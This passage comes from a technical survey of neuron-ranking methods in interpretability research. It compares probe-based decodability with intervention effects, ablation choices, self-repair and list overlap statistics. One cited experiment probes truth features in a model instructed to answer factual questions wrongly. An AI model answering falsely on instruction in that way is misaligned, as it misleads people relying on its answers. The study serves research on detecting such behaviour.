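A fairer comparison of the shares would give every list an edit of the same total length. The researcher would divide each list's edit by its length, $\sqrt{\sum_j(\alpha_j g_j)^2}$, and multiply it by a common length. Random lists rescaled in the same way would show how much any edit of that length achieves. But rescaling works poorly for a list of neurons with tiny gaps, because it pushes them very far from their usual values. Reporting the length of each edit beside $k$ is simpler, and it lets readers compare lists at equal length as well as at equal size.

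### Ranking by effect

Researchers can also rank neurons directly by the effect of an intervention and compare that order with a decodability ranking. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (Kadir, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) did this in five Qwen and Gemma models. Each model saw a short record with a website and its IP address, and had to copy one of them. The study first located between one and nine attention heads per model that mattered for the task. An attention head moves information from one token to another, and a neuron in this study is one number in a head's output.

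They zeroed each neuron in turn and measured how much less likely the correct answer became. They also measured how much each neuron's activation revealed about whether the prompt asked for a field from such a record. The same neuron topped both rankings in only one model. In three others the top neurons differed but belonged to the same head, and in the last they belonged to different heads.

The clearest case was Qwen3-8B. A classifier using only the neuron with the largest effect on the answer reached an AUROC of 0.665, compared with an average of 0.633 for randomly chosen neurons from the same head and 1.000 for the whole head. So the neuron that mattered most to the answer was little better than a random one for decoding.

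In the other four models, by contrast, the neuron with the largest effect had a decodability score of at least 0.969, well above the average for random neurons. Neurons with large effects are therefore often highly decodable, even when the two measures rank different neurons first. The comparison covers only the top neuron on each measure, and two nearly equal neurons can swap ranks. The scores also measure slightly different things, since one concerns copying the answer and the other recognising the type of question.

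Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, compared longer lists and intervened on both. Their units were not neurons but features from a sparse autoencoder. This is a network trained to rewrite a hidden state $h$ as a sum of directions from a large dictionary,

$$h\approx\sum_i f_i\,d_i ,$$

with most of the activations $f_i$ equal to zero at any time. A feature's direction $d_i$ usually involves many neurons, so the results do not carry over directly to a list of neurons. But a probe with weights $w$ has the output $w^\top h\approx\sum_i f_i\,(w^\top d_i)$, and the number $|w^\top d_i|$ plays the same part for a feature as the absolute weight does for a neuron.

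At layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, the team applied a probe that detects whether a statement is true. The model had instructions to answer factual questions wrongly. They ranked the 16,384 features by $|w^\top d_i|$, and again by how sensitive the model's preference for "True" over "False" was to a small change in each feature. The two lists shared 2 of their top 16 features, 7 of their top 50 and 22 of their top 200. The overlaps expected by chance are 0.02, 0.15 and 2.4. The overlap is much greater than chance, but at each cutoff more than 85% of the features on one list are missing from the other.

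Then they removed sets of features and counted how often the model's answer flipped between "True" and "False". Removing 16 features that were high on both lists flipped 13% of answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing features that only the probe ranked highly flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The model kept giving valid answers throughout, so the flips were not a sign of general breakdown.

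The 27% flip rate is close to a best case. Over five repetitions with 23 shared features, the average rates were 10.5% for the shared set, 5.9% for the probe-only set and 1.0% for the random set. When the team ranked features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the rates were 12.2%, 8.5% and 1.0%. The three sets ranked in the same order, but the shared features' lead over the probe-only features shrank considerably. The flip rate rose to 31% with 96 shared features but fell to 10% with 126, because the lowest-ranked features pushed the answer the other way.

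A sensitivity ranking is not necessarily more reliable than a ranking by probe weight. Removing the 16 most sensitive features flipped only 5.4% of answers, about the same as removing the 16 that the probe weighted most (6.1%). Sensitivity describes the effect of a tiny change in a feature. Removing a feature that is hardly ever active usually does nothing, however sensitive the output is to it.

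A probe can still identify the right features if the ranking takes activations into account. Tiwari and colleagues also selected 16 features by their contribution to the probe's output, which is weight multiplied by activation. They did not use the model's answers to select these features, yet removing them flipped 17.6% of the answers, almost as many as deleting the probe's entire direction (18.1%). The ranking that failed in this experiment therefore did so because it used raw weights. For neurons, the nearest equivalent to ranking by contribution is to rank by the weights on standardised activations.

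In a run with 800 statements, removing the shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only four from "False" to "True", so these features seem to supply evidence for "True". Removing them also lowered the model's accuracy from 40% to 33%, so it did not make the model honest. Accuracy was already low because the model had been instructed to answer wrongly. These results come from one model, one layer and one autoencoder.

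### Weakly decodable but causal

In most of the cases so far, information is present but the network does not use it. The converse also occurs. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) studied a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and processes one token for each. An additional token, called CLS, collects information from the patches, and the network computes its answer from that token. They trained the network to count from one to ten black squares and rectangles on a white background until it made no mistakes.

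They then took pairs of images that were identical except that one contained a square and a rectangle and the other only the square. While the network processed the one-object image, they replaced the activations of the square's token at a single layer with those recorded from the two-object image. At the middle layers, this changed the network's answer from 1 to 2, even though the square's patch was the same in both images. The reverse replacement changed the answer from 2 to 1.

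Linear probes could not accurately read the count from the object tokens at those layers. At the final layers, they read it from the same tokens with above 90% accuracy, but patching the tokens there had no effect. Similarly, probes read the count from the CLS token with about 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but patching that token changed the answer only at the final layers.

| Token | Middle layers | Final layers |
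|---|---|---|
| Object | weakly decodable, changes the answer | decodable, no effect |
| CLS | decodable, no effect | decodable, changes the answer |

Huang and Chang suggest that in the middle layers, attention is still reading from the object tokens and writing to the CLS token. If so, patching CLS there has no lasting effect because later layers overwrite it. By the final layers, CLS holds the answer, and the object tokens hold a copy of the count that the model no longer uses. They call this account preliminary.

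Part of the mismatch may arise because the probe had a harder task. It had to choose among ten counts after training on at most 750 images, while patching only had to move the answer from 1 to 2. A vague signal that the image contains something else would be enough for that. Consistent with this, patching had only a partial effect with larger counts. When the rectangle's token came from an image with three objects, the answer rose from 1 to 2 but never reached 3. The study covered 20 pairs of images and tested whole tokens, not neurons.

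Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, found a similar split in two models that both understand and generate images. Probes could read spatial information from the understanding pathway, but only removing a direction from the generation pathway selectively harmed spatial reasoning.

Researchers often shortlist the neurons that a probe ranks highest and intervene only on those. This can show that the network doesn't use a neuron even though a probe can decode information from it, but it can't find neurons that the network uses and the probe ranks low. To look for those, researchers have to include some neurons from outside the shortlist, or start by ranking neurons by the effect of intervening on them.

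## How an intervention test can mislead

An intervention can decide between two rankings if the same edit to the top neurons of each list changes the network's output by clearly different amounts. A small example shows how the comparison can fail. Suppose three neurons each have an activation of 6 on plural nouns and 4 on singular nouns, and the later layers predict a plural verb whenever the score

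$$s=x_1+x_2+x_3-15$$

is above zero. A plural noun scores 3 and a singular noun −3. The network uses all three neurons equally.

One ranking puts $x_1$ and $x_2$ on top, and another puts $x_2$ and $x_3$ there. Setting either pair to its singular values on a plural noun lowers the score to −1 and changes the prediction, so the test correctly finds no difference between the two rankings. A third ranking puts $x_1$ on top together with a neuron that the network ignores. The same edit now lowers the score only to 1, and the prediction stays plural. Someone who only counts changed predictions couldn't tell this ranking from one with two ignored neurons on top. The scores differ, though, so it is better to record the margin between the two candidate words than only which word wins.

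### Zero, average or donor value

The result also depends on what researchers put in a neuron's place. They mostly use zero, the neuron's average over many inputs, or a donor value, which is the neuron's activation on another input. In the example, replacing $x_1$ alone gives these scores:

| Replacement for $x_1$ | Plural noun (3 before) | Singular noun (−3 before) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | −3 | −7 |
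| Average (5) | 2 | −2 |
| Donor of the other number | 1 | −1 |
| Donor of the same number | 3 | −3 |

Zero is the only replacement that reverses the plural prediction, and it does so only because it lies far outside the neuron's usual range. Zeroing gives $x_1$ an extremely singular value on every noun rather than removing the information about number, so the score of a singular noun also falls.

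Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all these replacements on one scale. Take two inputs that differ only in the property, and let the neuron's activation be $a$ on the input under test and $a'$ on its partner, with midpoint $m$. A replacement value $v$ then has the dose

$$\lambda(v)=\frac{2(m-v)}{a'-a}.$$

The dose is 1 if the activation is unchanged, 0 if it is set to the pair's midpoint, and −1 if it is set to the partner's value. Zeroing $x_1$ on a plural noun gives a dose of $2(5-0)/(4-6)=-5$, which is five times the neuron's natural signal with the sign reversed. On a singular noun the dose is +5. A researcher who zeroes a neuron doesn't choose the dose, and it varies between inputs. Replacing the activation with the neuron's average gives a dose near 0 overall, but not for every pair. If the average is 5.5 and a pair has activations of 5.1 and 4.9,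 the dose for the input at 5.1 is 5, so the replacement strengthens the signal instead of removing it.

Different replacements for a neuron's activation test different things. Zeroing it tests whether the network depends on the activation, including any part that is the same on every input. Replacing it with its average keeps that constant part and tests only whether the network depends on the variation. Replacing it with the activation from an input with the other label tests whether the network responds to the difference between the labels.

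Zeroing neurons can have a large effect even when replacing their activations with values from other inputs has almost none. Yavuz studied 12 neurons in a model answering questions about capital cities, and zeroing them weakened the right answer by 27%. The group passed the usual checks: random neurons had almost no effect, the effects of single neurons added up, and the result carried over to ten new questions. But the neurons' activations typically varied by only 0.12 between questions, compared with a typical size of 2.53, so replacing them with values from other questions changed almost nothing. Zeroing removed a nearly constant signal that the model needed for its answer, and nothing in the results connects the neurons to Paris or any other particular answer.

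Replacing a neuron's activation with its average or with a value from a donor input can also produce states that never occur in the network otherwise. In the example, $x_1$ is always 4 or 6, never its average of 5. A donor value is a real activation, but combining it with activations from another input may produce a state unlike any real one. Suppose $x_1$ and a suppressor share noise that the later layers cancel. Replacing $x_1$ with its value from another noun breaks the cancellation and changes the score, even if both nouns have the same grammatical number. Patching from donors with the same label measures how much of an effect comes from this mismatch.

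### When the rest of the network makes up the loss

If several neurons carry the same signal, removing one of them may have no effect. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) found six MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that raise the probability of words starting with a vowel after "an". They measured effects by KL divergence, which is 0 if the predicted probabilities for the next word stay the same and grows as they change more. On 8,000 prompts ending in "an", zeroing all six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99, while zeroing six random neurons gave divergences close to 0.

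To see what each of the six neurons contributes, Shilov and colleagues then zeroed almost all the other MLP neurons in the same six layers and tested every subset of the six on 100 prompts.

| Removed from the six | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| None | 0.06 |
| Any one neuron | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| The strongest neuron and one other | 0.65 |
| Those two and a third | 2.20 |
| All six | 4.56 |

In this reduced network, a ranking by single ablations would rate all six neurons the same as neurons that do nothing. Yet keeping only the strongest of the six lowers the divergence from 4.56 to 0.68. Shilov and colleagues call this pattern redundant voting. But in another group, which helps copy names from earlier in a text, removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

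Neurons that aren't copies can also make up for a missing component. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed attention layers from a language model and found that another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training and so might teach a network to keep backups.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same behaviour in single attention heads on ordinary text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score of the correct next word, but removing the head lowers that score by only 0.2, they call the 0.3 difference self-repair. They found self-repair in several model families, but its size varied greatly from one word to the next. Sometimes it exceeded the head's contribution, so the model did better without the head.

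Part of the repair needs no other neuron. Before the last step, the network divides the hidden state by a number $S$ proportional to its length. Removing a component usually shortens the hidden state, so the network divides by a smaller number $S'$, and every remaining contribution grows. If $D$ is the change in the head's direct contribution, the score changes by

$$\Big(\frac{S}{S'}-1\Big)\cdot\text{score}+\frac{S}{S'}\cdot D .$$

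If the score is 10, the head contributed 0.5 and the ratio is 1.02, the change is $0.2-0.51=-0.31$, so a 2% change in length offsets almost 40% of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect accounts for perhaps 30% of self-repair. How often it occurs depends on the replacement value. For one head, on the words where that head contributed most, the hidden state became shorter in 91% of cases with donor values, 99% with the average and 100% with zero.

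They also traced some of the repair to small sets of MLP neurons that normally cancel part of a head's output and stop when the head is gone, and they doubted that one mechanism explains all of the repair. Ahmad and colleagues argue for a single mechanism. In four models that judge whether a statement is true, they found one or two neurons per model that account for 53 to 57% of the verdict. They weakened the signal in those neurons step by step and tracked 81 later units. If a unit were a backup that switches on when the signal disappears, its contribution would stay flat and then rise. For 68 of the 81, it changed linearly instead, and 52 of these opposed the main neurons. On this account, ablation releases opposition already present in the intact model. The evidence covers a single task, and the researchers chose the 81 units because their output weights favour or suppress words about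 truth. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked, far below Rushing and Nanda's estimate for heads.

On either account, a ranking by loss after ablation reflects how hard each neuron is to replace, which can greatly understate what the neuron contributes to the intact network.

Removing neurons in groups is the obvious remedy. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), a paper on backup components, removes the main circuit first and then looks for components that were weak before but have become important. For neurons, this means removing the top of a list and ranking the rest again. Another option is to ablate the feature's direction, which removes it from every unit at once. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) recommends this approach and reports that ablating a single unit that separates function words from content words changed predictions by less than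 0.001 nats of KL divergence. Ablating the direction is a better test of whether the network uses the property, but it no longer tests a particular list of neurons.

### An intervention on the probe

Blicharz and Grunwald (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, looked for neurons whose activations indicate whether a person or a language model wrote a text. For each of six text generators, they gave BERT 7,500 passages, half of them written by people. They recorded the state of BERT's CLS token, an extra token at the start of each passage, after each of the 12 layers, and joined the 12 states into a vector of 9,216 numbers.

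They standardised the activations and fitted a probe with an L1 penalty 15 times per generator, using five data splits under each of three random seeds. For each generator, between 45 and 62 neurons were stable, meaning they received a nonzero weight in at least 12 of the 15 fits. A second probe, with an L2 penalty and all 9,216 neurons, classified 90.5 to 98.8% of held-out passages correctly. A probe retrained on only the stable neurons still reached 86.5 to 97.2%, which is good evidence that authorship can be decoded from those neurons.

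They then intervened in two ways on the 53 to 92 neurons chosen in each fit. For patching, they took a human passage and gave these neurons their values from an AI passage of the same genre. For ablation, they set the neurons to their averages. The table shows how many human passages the second probe reclassified as AI after patching, and how many percentage points of accuracy it lost after ablation.

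| Generator | Reclassified, chosen neurons | Reclassified, random neurons | Accuracy lost to ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.23% | 0.08% | 0.03 |
| GPT-2 | 3.13% | 0.32% | 0.11 |
| MPT | 1.52% | 0.14% | 0.05 |
| Mistral | 1.73% | 0.12% | 0.10 |
| LLaMA | 1.07% | 0.11% | 0.11 |
| Cohere | 8.15% | 0.79% | 1.06 |

Patching the chosen neurons from AI passages into human ones changed the probe's verdict 10 to 16 times as often as patching random neurons, and patching from human passages into AI ones did so 7 to 12 times as often. Ablating the chosen neurons had almost no effect except for Cohere. Blicharz and Grunwald conclude that the neurons are sufficient to drive the probe's AI predictions, and that the signal is easy to add but hard to remove.

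Both interventions took place on stored activations. After changing the neurons, nobody ran the rest of BERT, and the outcome is the verdict of the second probe. That probe is linear, with log-odds of $b+\sum_j w_jh_j$, so patching a set $S$ changes the log-odds by exactly

$$\sum_{j\in S} w_j\,\big(h_j^{\text{donor}}-h_j\big).$$

The change in the probe's log-odds can be calculated before the intervention. It is the sum, over the replaced neurons, of each neuron's weight times the change in its value. Averaged over passages and donors, the change in value is the neuron's difference in means between AI and human texts. In one case that Blicharz and Grunwald describe in full, replacing 62 values raised the probe's probability of AI authorship from 0.007 to 0.654. That is a change of about 5.6 in log-odds, the sum of 62 such products.

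The test therefore shows which neurons the probe depends on. It would give the same result if BERT's later layers used none of the listed neurons, or if the 9,216 columns had not come from a network. In a running BERT, an edit to layer 1 would also change the values in layers 2 to 12, but here those values stayed as recorded. BERT also has no output about authorship, because it was trained to fill in missing words. To learn whether BERT uses these neurons, a researcher would have to edit them during a run and look for a change in the words it predicts.

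The advantage over random neurons is also unsurprising, because the L1 probe selected these neurons for separating AI from human texts, and the second probe learned the same distinction from the same training passages.

After the ablation, the other 9,000 or so terms in the linear probe's sum stay the same, and they are enough to keep most verdicts right. Blicharz and Grunwald attribute this result to thousands of redundant neurons that compensate for the loss, but a fixed linear probe cannot compensate. The result shows that many neurons carry information about authorship, but it does not show that BERT has backup neurons.

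The measurements also account for part of the contrast between "easy to inject" and "hard to erase". With equal numbers of human and AI passages, the overall average lies halfway between the two class averages, so ablation shifts a typical passage only half as far as a donor does. In the accuracy figure, passages that an edit corrects also offset those it spoils, while the reclassification rate counts changes in only one direction.

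The experiment would be appropriate if a company deployed BERT plus this probe as a detector and wanted to know which activations the detector's final step relies on. The sum gives an exact answer to that question, but no information about BERT on its own.

An intervention test that measures only the probe's output can favor the wrong list of features. Tiwari and colleagues recorded both the probe's output and the model's answers in their test of truth features. Removing the 16 features with the largest probe weights shifted the probe's output by 16%, while removing 16 features that ranked high for both the probe and the model shifted it by only 5%. But removing the second set changed about twice as many of the model's answers.

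### Controls

An intervention test should use several random control sets, each with the same number of neurons in each layer as the tested set. Blicharz and Grunwald drew 20 sets per fit but matched only the total number of neurons. For the four generators tuned to follow instructions, 30 to 36% of the stable neurons come from BERT's last layer, compared with about 8% for a random set spread over all 12 layers. Some of the stable neurons' advantage over the random sets may therefore come from the layer rather than the particular neurons.

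Comparing the chosen neurons with a random set, even a well-matched one, can't identify neurons that matter for every question alike, such as those in Yavuz's capital-city questions. To detect them, the test must replace the chosen neurons' values with donor values from inputs that differ in the property, and also from inputs that share the property but differ in other ways.

The length of an edit also influences how much effect it has, which is why the mean-shift edit favored the difference-in-means list. Length doesn't explain the result from Tiwari and colleagues, because their more effective set of features removed only 5.7% of the hidden state's length, while the 16 features with the largest probe weights removed 13.9%.

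Zhang and colleagues made the equivalent check on directions. In Chameleon-7B, a model trained on text and images, they removed one direction that separates the two kinds of input and tested the model on text alone. At one early layer, this lowered accuracy on a navigation task by 27.6 points but raised accuracy on Boolean expressions by 5.6, whereas a general breakdown would have lowered both. Over the first eight layers, accuracy fell by 15.2 points more on the navigation task than on Boolean expressions. For random directions that removed as much of the activations' squared length, this gap was −1.9 points.

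Testing several edit strengths is better than testing one, since a weak edit may do nothing and a strong one may break the network. If the better of two lists changes with the strength, neither is better in general. Choosing the strength with the best result and then reporting that result also overstates how good the list is. When Zhang and colleagues had to choose a strength, they repeated the search on 125 examples and tested the chosen values on another 125, where the effects remained. In most models the effects held over a wide range of strengths, but in one they appeared abruptly.

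A test of unrelated abilities may miss damage to closely related ones. An edit for number should turn "walks" into "walk" without changing the tense or the choice of verb. Antverg and Belinkov check the choice of verb by requiring the predicted word to keep its lemma. To check other properties, such as tense, researchers need to measure them on the same sentences.

### Completeness and selectivity

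Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, proposed two scores for the edit itself. Completeness measures how fully the edit changes the target property, and selectivity measures how little it changes other properties. (Selectivity in control tasks is a different measure.) Both scores come from validation probes, which the researchers train on separate data and apply to the hidden state before and after the edit.

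Let $P$ be a validation probe's probabilities before the edit, $\hat P$ its probabilities afterwards, and $\delta$ the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. For an edit that should turn one label into another,

$$\text{completeness}=1-\delta(\hat P,P^*),\qquad \text{selectivity}=1-\frac{\delta(\hat P,P)}{\max(1-\min P,\ \max P)} .$$

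Here $P^*$ puts all the probability on the new label, and the selectivity formula uses the probe for a property that should stay the same. If an edit meant to make a noun plural leaves the number probe at 90% plural, completeness is 0.9. If a probe for an unrelated property moves from 80% to 60%, the distance is 0.2 out of a possible 0.8, so selectivity is 0.75. For an edit that should remove a property, the completeness target is equal probabilities, and the score is scaled so that the worst case is 0. Reliability, the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, is low if either score is low.

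Canby and colleagues tested these scores in BERT on sentences such as "the boy with the keys locks the door", with the verb masked. The target property was the grammatical number of the subject ("boy"). The property that should stay unchanged was the grammatical number of a noun between the subject and the verb ("keys"). The table shows each method at the edit strength that gave it the highest reliability in BERT's last layer.

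| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | moves the state across linear probes' boundaries | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | changes the state to alter a small neural network's verdict | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP | deletes the directions that linear probes use | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | deletes a small set of directions | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

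INLP, the repeated projection behind amnesic probing, deletes the directions that linear probes find. AlterRep uses the same probes but moves the state to the other label, and it scores far higher. Canby and colleagues suggest that no real input corresponds to a deletion, because every English subject has a number, whereas "boys" is a natural counterpart of "boy". The validation probes were never trained on a state without number, so their predictions for one may be unreliable and may partly explain INLP's low score.

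AlterRep also changed BERT's behaviour the most. BERT preferred the right verb form in 98.6% of sentences before the edit, and in almost none after it at most edit strengths. FGSM and similar methods did best in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep did best in layers 10 to 12. For each method, stronger edits eventually lowered selectivity. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) reports the same scores for four editing methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Pythia-70M.

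A researcher could use these scores to compare two neuron lists more fairly by strengthening the edit to each list until both reach the same completeness, then comparing selectivity and the effect on the network's predictions. Completeness alone would bring back the problem in the AI-text study, since it measures a probe's output on the edited activations. It can show that the edit did what the researcher intended, but only the network's own output can show that the property matters to its predictions.

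### What a null or a positive result permits

If an edit leaves the output unchanged, the network didn't need the edited neurons for that output, given the replacement values and with the rest of the network intact. To call the neurons unused, the researcher must also show that the edit could have changed the output. High completeness helps show this, as does a larger edit in the same place that changes the output. Shilov and colleagues include such a check when they test whether a group of neurons is sufficient. They keep the group and zero the other MLP neurons in its layers, except for a few that rank among the most important neurons on more than a fifth of all prompts. They count an unchanged prediction as evidence of sufficiency only if the prediction changes when they zero the group too. Otherwise, those layers may not matter for that prompt.

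After a null result, it is useful to repeat the test with donor values. In the example at the start, replacing $x_1$ and $x_2$ with their averages lowers the score from 3 to 1, so the prediction stays plural. Replacing them with values from a singular input lowers the score to −1, which changes the prediction to singular.

If an edit changes the output, the researcher may say that the network responds to these neurons at the values the edit gave them. If the test also uses matched random sets of neurons and donors that share the property, the claim can extend to this property and to values that occur naturally. Other neurons might still have the same effect. Yavuz tested this kind of edit on two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. He replaced the activations of 12 MLP neurons with their activations on the simpler question of who the main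 character is, and the model's preferred answer changed from Scar to Simba. Across three small models, the same kind of edit worked for 28 of 32 combinations of model and question, and for none with random neurons.

He then tried all 4,096 subsets of each group. For the *Lion King* question, 4 of the 12 neurons were enough to change one model's preferred answer. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two subsets with no neurons in common each changed the preferred answer. So two rankings could both pass the test without sharing any top neurons.

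This appeared to happen more often when the model was less confident. Separate subsets worked in 13 of the 15 cases where the right answer had led by a small margin and in 4 of the 13 where it had led by a larger one, though Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the results. Donor values from unrelated two-step questions also produced about half of the full effect, so part of the change came from disrupting the right answer rather than supplying "Simba". Yavuz recommends reporting the original margin, the sizes of all the subsets that work, and a donor control.

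## Comparing lists: what agreement and repeatability show

Two rankings can pass the same intervention test without sharing any top neurons. When they do share some, researchers often take it as a good sign, whether the rankings come from different methods or from two runs of one method. Some overlap will occur by chance, so the first step is to work out how much.

### Overlap by chance

Suppose two methods each pick 100 of BERT's 768 neurons at random. Each neuron on the first list has a 100 in 768 chance of being on the second, so the lists share on average

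$$\frac{100\times100}{768}\approx13$$

neurons. Three random lists of 100 share $100^3/768^2\approx1.7$. The number shared by two lists varies with a standard deviation of about 3, so 20 shared neurons would turn up by luck two or three times in a hundred.

Chance overlap grows quickly with list length. Two random top-10 lists share 0.13 neurons on average, while two random top-400 lists share 208, more than half of each list.

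Papers report overlap in two ways that are easy to confuse: the fraction of each list that is shared, and the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of shared neurons divided by the number of distinct neurons across both lists. If two top-50 lists share 30 neurons, the shared fraction is $30/50 = 0.6$, while the Jaccard overlap is $30/(50+50-30) \approx 0.43$. For lists of equal length, a shared fraction of $p$ corresponds to a Jaccard overlap of $p/(2-p)$.

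| Shared neurons, two top-50 lists | Fraction of each list | Jaccard overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 (chance) | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| 25 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 30 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| 40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |

Random lists are also too easy a baseline when both methods use the same data. Suppose no neuron carries any information about grammatical number, and we rank all 768 on the same 200 nouns, once by difference in means and once by correlation with the label. A few neurons will still differ between singular and plural nouns by luck. Both methods will pick out those neurons, because with equal classes the correlation is the difference in means divided by twice the neuron's standard deviation. The two lists could be almost identical even though none of the neurons on them carries information about number. A better baseline is the overlap between the two lists after shuffling the labels and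 rerunning both methods.

### Scoring methods by a vote

Fan and colleagues based an evaluation on agreement between methods, proposing that neurons found by several methods carry more information than neurons found by one. They had shown that a classifier gives good scores even to random neurons, and they thought it infeasible to label the correct neurons by hand, partly because different sets of neurons can encode the same concept.

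They compared six methods: linear probes with an L1, an L2 and an elastic-net penalty, the greedy Gaussian rule, the difference in means, and IoU. The models were BERT, RoBERTa and XLM-R. With $S_a$ for the top $s$ neurons of method $a$ and $M$ for the number of methods, their first score is the average Jaccard overlap with the other methods:

$$o(a,b)=\frac{|S_a\cap S_b|}{|S_a\cup S_b|},\qquad \text{AvgOverlap}(a)=\frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{b\neq a}o(a,b).$$

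AvgOverlap ignores the order within each list. The second score, NeuronVote, takes it into account by giving a neuron $s-i$ points for position $i$ on a method's list. The points from the other methods are added up, the $s$ neurons with the most points form a combined list $S_{\text{best}}$, and the method's score is $o(S_a,S_{\text{best}})$. (The paper describes an ascending sort, which would put the neurons with the fewest points first, so it presumably means a descending one.)

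The table gives their scores for parts of speech in BERT, averaged over top-10, top-30 and top-50 lists.

| Method | AvgOverlap | NeuronVote |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.269 | 0.532 |
| Elastic net | 0.258 | 0.514 |
| L1 | 0.240 | 0.473 |
| L2 | 0.177 | 0.362 |
| IoU | 0.156 | 0.365 |
| Greedy Gaussian | 0.086 | 0.169 |
| Random neurons | 0.021 | 0.021 |

The random score matches the chance formula, which predicts Jaccard overlaps of about 0.007, 0.020 and 0.034 at the three sizes, for an average of 0.020. All six methods score higher, so none of them selects neurons at random.

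Only the closest pairs of ranking methods share over 60% of their rankings, the figure given in the paper's abstract for the methods in general. In BERT, the difference in means overlapped with the elastic net by up to 66%, and the elastic net with L1 by up to 64%. The L2 list overlapped with any other list by at most 29%, and the Gaussian list did not overlap much with any of them. The highest average overlap was 27% in BERT and 47% in RoBERTa, both well below 60%.

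The closest pairs may overlap more than the percentages suggest. Fan and colleagues describe the pairwise figure as a plain intersection, but they report that random lists overlapped by less than 3%. That fits a Jaccard overlap, expected to be 2% for random lists, better than a shared fraction of each list, expected to be 3.9%. If 66% is a Jaccard overlap, the two lists in that pair share about 80% of their neurons.

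### How the choice of methods affects the vote

Three of the six methods are the same linear classifier with different penalties. Fan and colleagues set both penalties to 0.01, so their elastic-net probe is their L1 probe with a light L2 term added. The lists from those two probes are therefore likely to overlap.

The difference in means looks like a more independent witness because it involves no classifier. But an L1 probe and the difference in means have a common starting point. While all the weights in an L1 probe are zero, neuron $j$ keeps a weight of zero as long as

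$$\lvert\operatorname{cov}(h_j,y)\rvert\le\lambda_1/n,$$

where $y$ is the label and $n$ the number of examples. If we start with a very large penalty and lower it, the first neuron to get a weight is therefore the one with the largest covariance with the label, which is also the one with the largest difference in means. After that the two rankings can diverge, because the probe takes into account what its first neurons already explain. How much of the 66% comes from this link would depend on the strength of the penalty, and the published scores cannot settle it.

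Fan and colleagues argue that their scores do not just reward similar methods, since the difference in means and IoU both work directly from activation statistics but score very differently. That is a fair point about those two methods. They also concede that their approach has the same weakness as any vote. Several methods that always produce nearly the same list can form a "lobby" and lower the score of a method that produces a different one, and a method that finds entirely different neurons will score badly even if it is right. They consider the second case more theoretical than practical if the methods are diverse.

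The greedy Gaussian rule may be an example of a method that produces a useful list but agrees poorly with the others. It has the lowest agreement score of the six methods, which Fan and colleagues connect to memorising by its classifier, but its top ten neurons were the best list for both of Antverg and Belinkov's probes. If ten neurons in a layer carry the same signal, this rule and the difference in means should disagree about most of the top ten, even if neither makes a mistake.

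High agreement with other methods can also mislead. To show how others could use their framework, Fan and colleagues introduced a seventh method, which divides the difference in means by the neuron's range of activations. It got NeuronVote scores between 0.40 and 0.48 in BERT, which they take as a reason to trust it. But it overlapped most with the difference in means, which was already one of the methods used to compute the score. A slightly altered copy of any popular method would score well for the same reason.

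The argument also has an internal tension. If several sets of neurons can encode a concept equally well, as Fan and colleagues say, then two sound methods may well find different sets, and the difference would not be evidence against either method.

Changes in agreement can still be a useful diagnostic. Between layers 6 and 12 of BERT, the NeuronVote score of the L1 list fell from 0.545 to 0.395 and that of the elastic-net list from 0.544 to 0.391, while that of the difference-in-means list fell only from 0.550 to 0.515. Fan and colleagues suspect that neurons in the last layers are highly correlated. L1 lists are unreliable when neurons are near-copies of each other, so a drop like this is a reason to look for groups of near-copies before interpreting the list.

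### What repeatability measures

Repeating a ranking on new data or with a new random seed shows how much the list depends on chance in the sampling. Near-ties are one source of instability. Suppose neuron A's average activation differs by 1.0 between singular and plural nouns and neuron B's by 0.9, both have a standard deviation of 1, and their noise is independent. With 400 nouns in each class, B will rank above A about 16% of the time. With 1,600 per class, that falls to about 2%.

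How stable a list looks also depends on how much the training samples differ. In the study of AI-written text, Blicharz and Grunwald fitted their L1 probe using five-fold cross-validation. The neurons chosen in two fits had a Jaccard overlap of 0.67 to 0.76 on average, against less than 0.005 by chance, but any two fits shared roughly three quarters or more of their training passages. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) redrew the training set with replacement for each fit, and their L1 selections overlapped by 0.45 to 0.69.

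Resampling can come with a mathematical guarantee, as *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) shows for the related problem of finding the concept that best describes a given neuron in a vision model. The method redraws the dataset 100 times, picks the best-scoring concept each time, and collects the most frequent winners until they account for 95 of the 100 runs. This gives a lower bound on the probability that the collection contains the right concept, but only if the right concept would score higher than every other candidate by some fixed margin on unlimited data. Resampling therefore addresses the error from limited data, but if the score itself favours the wrong concept, or the wrong neuron, more data makes the wrong answer more repeatable.

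### A repeatable ranking that fails

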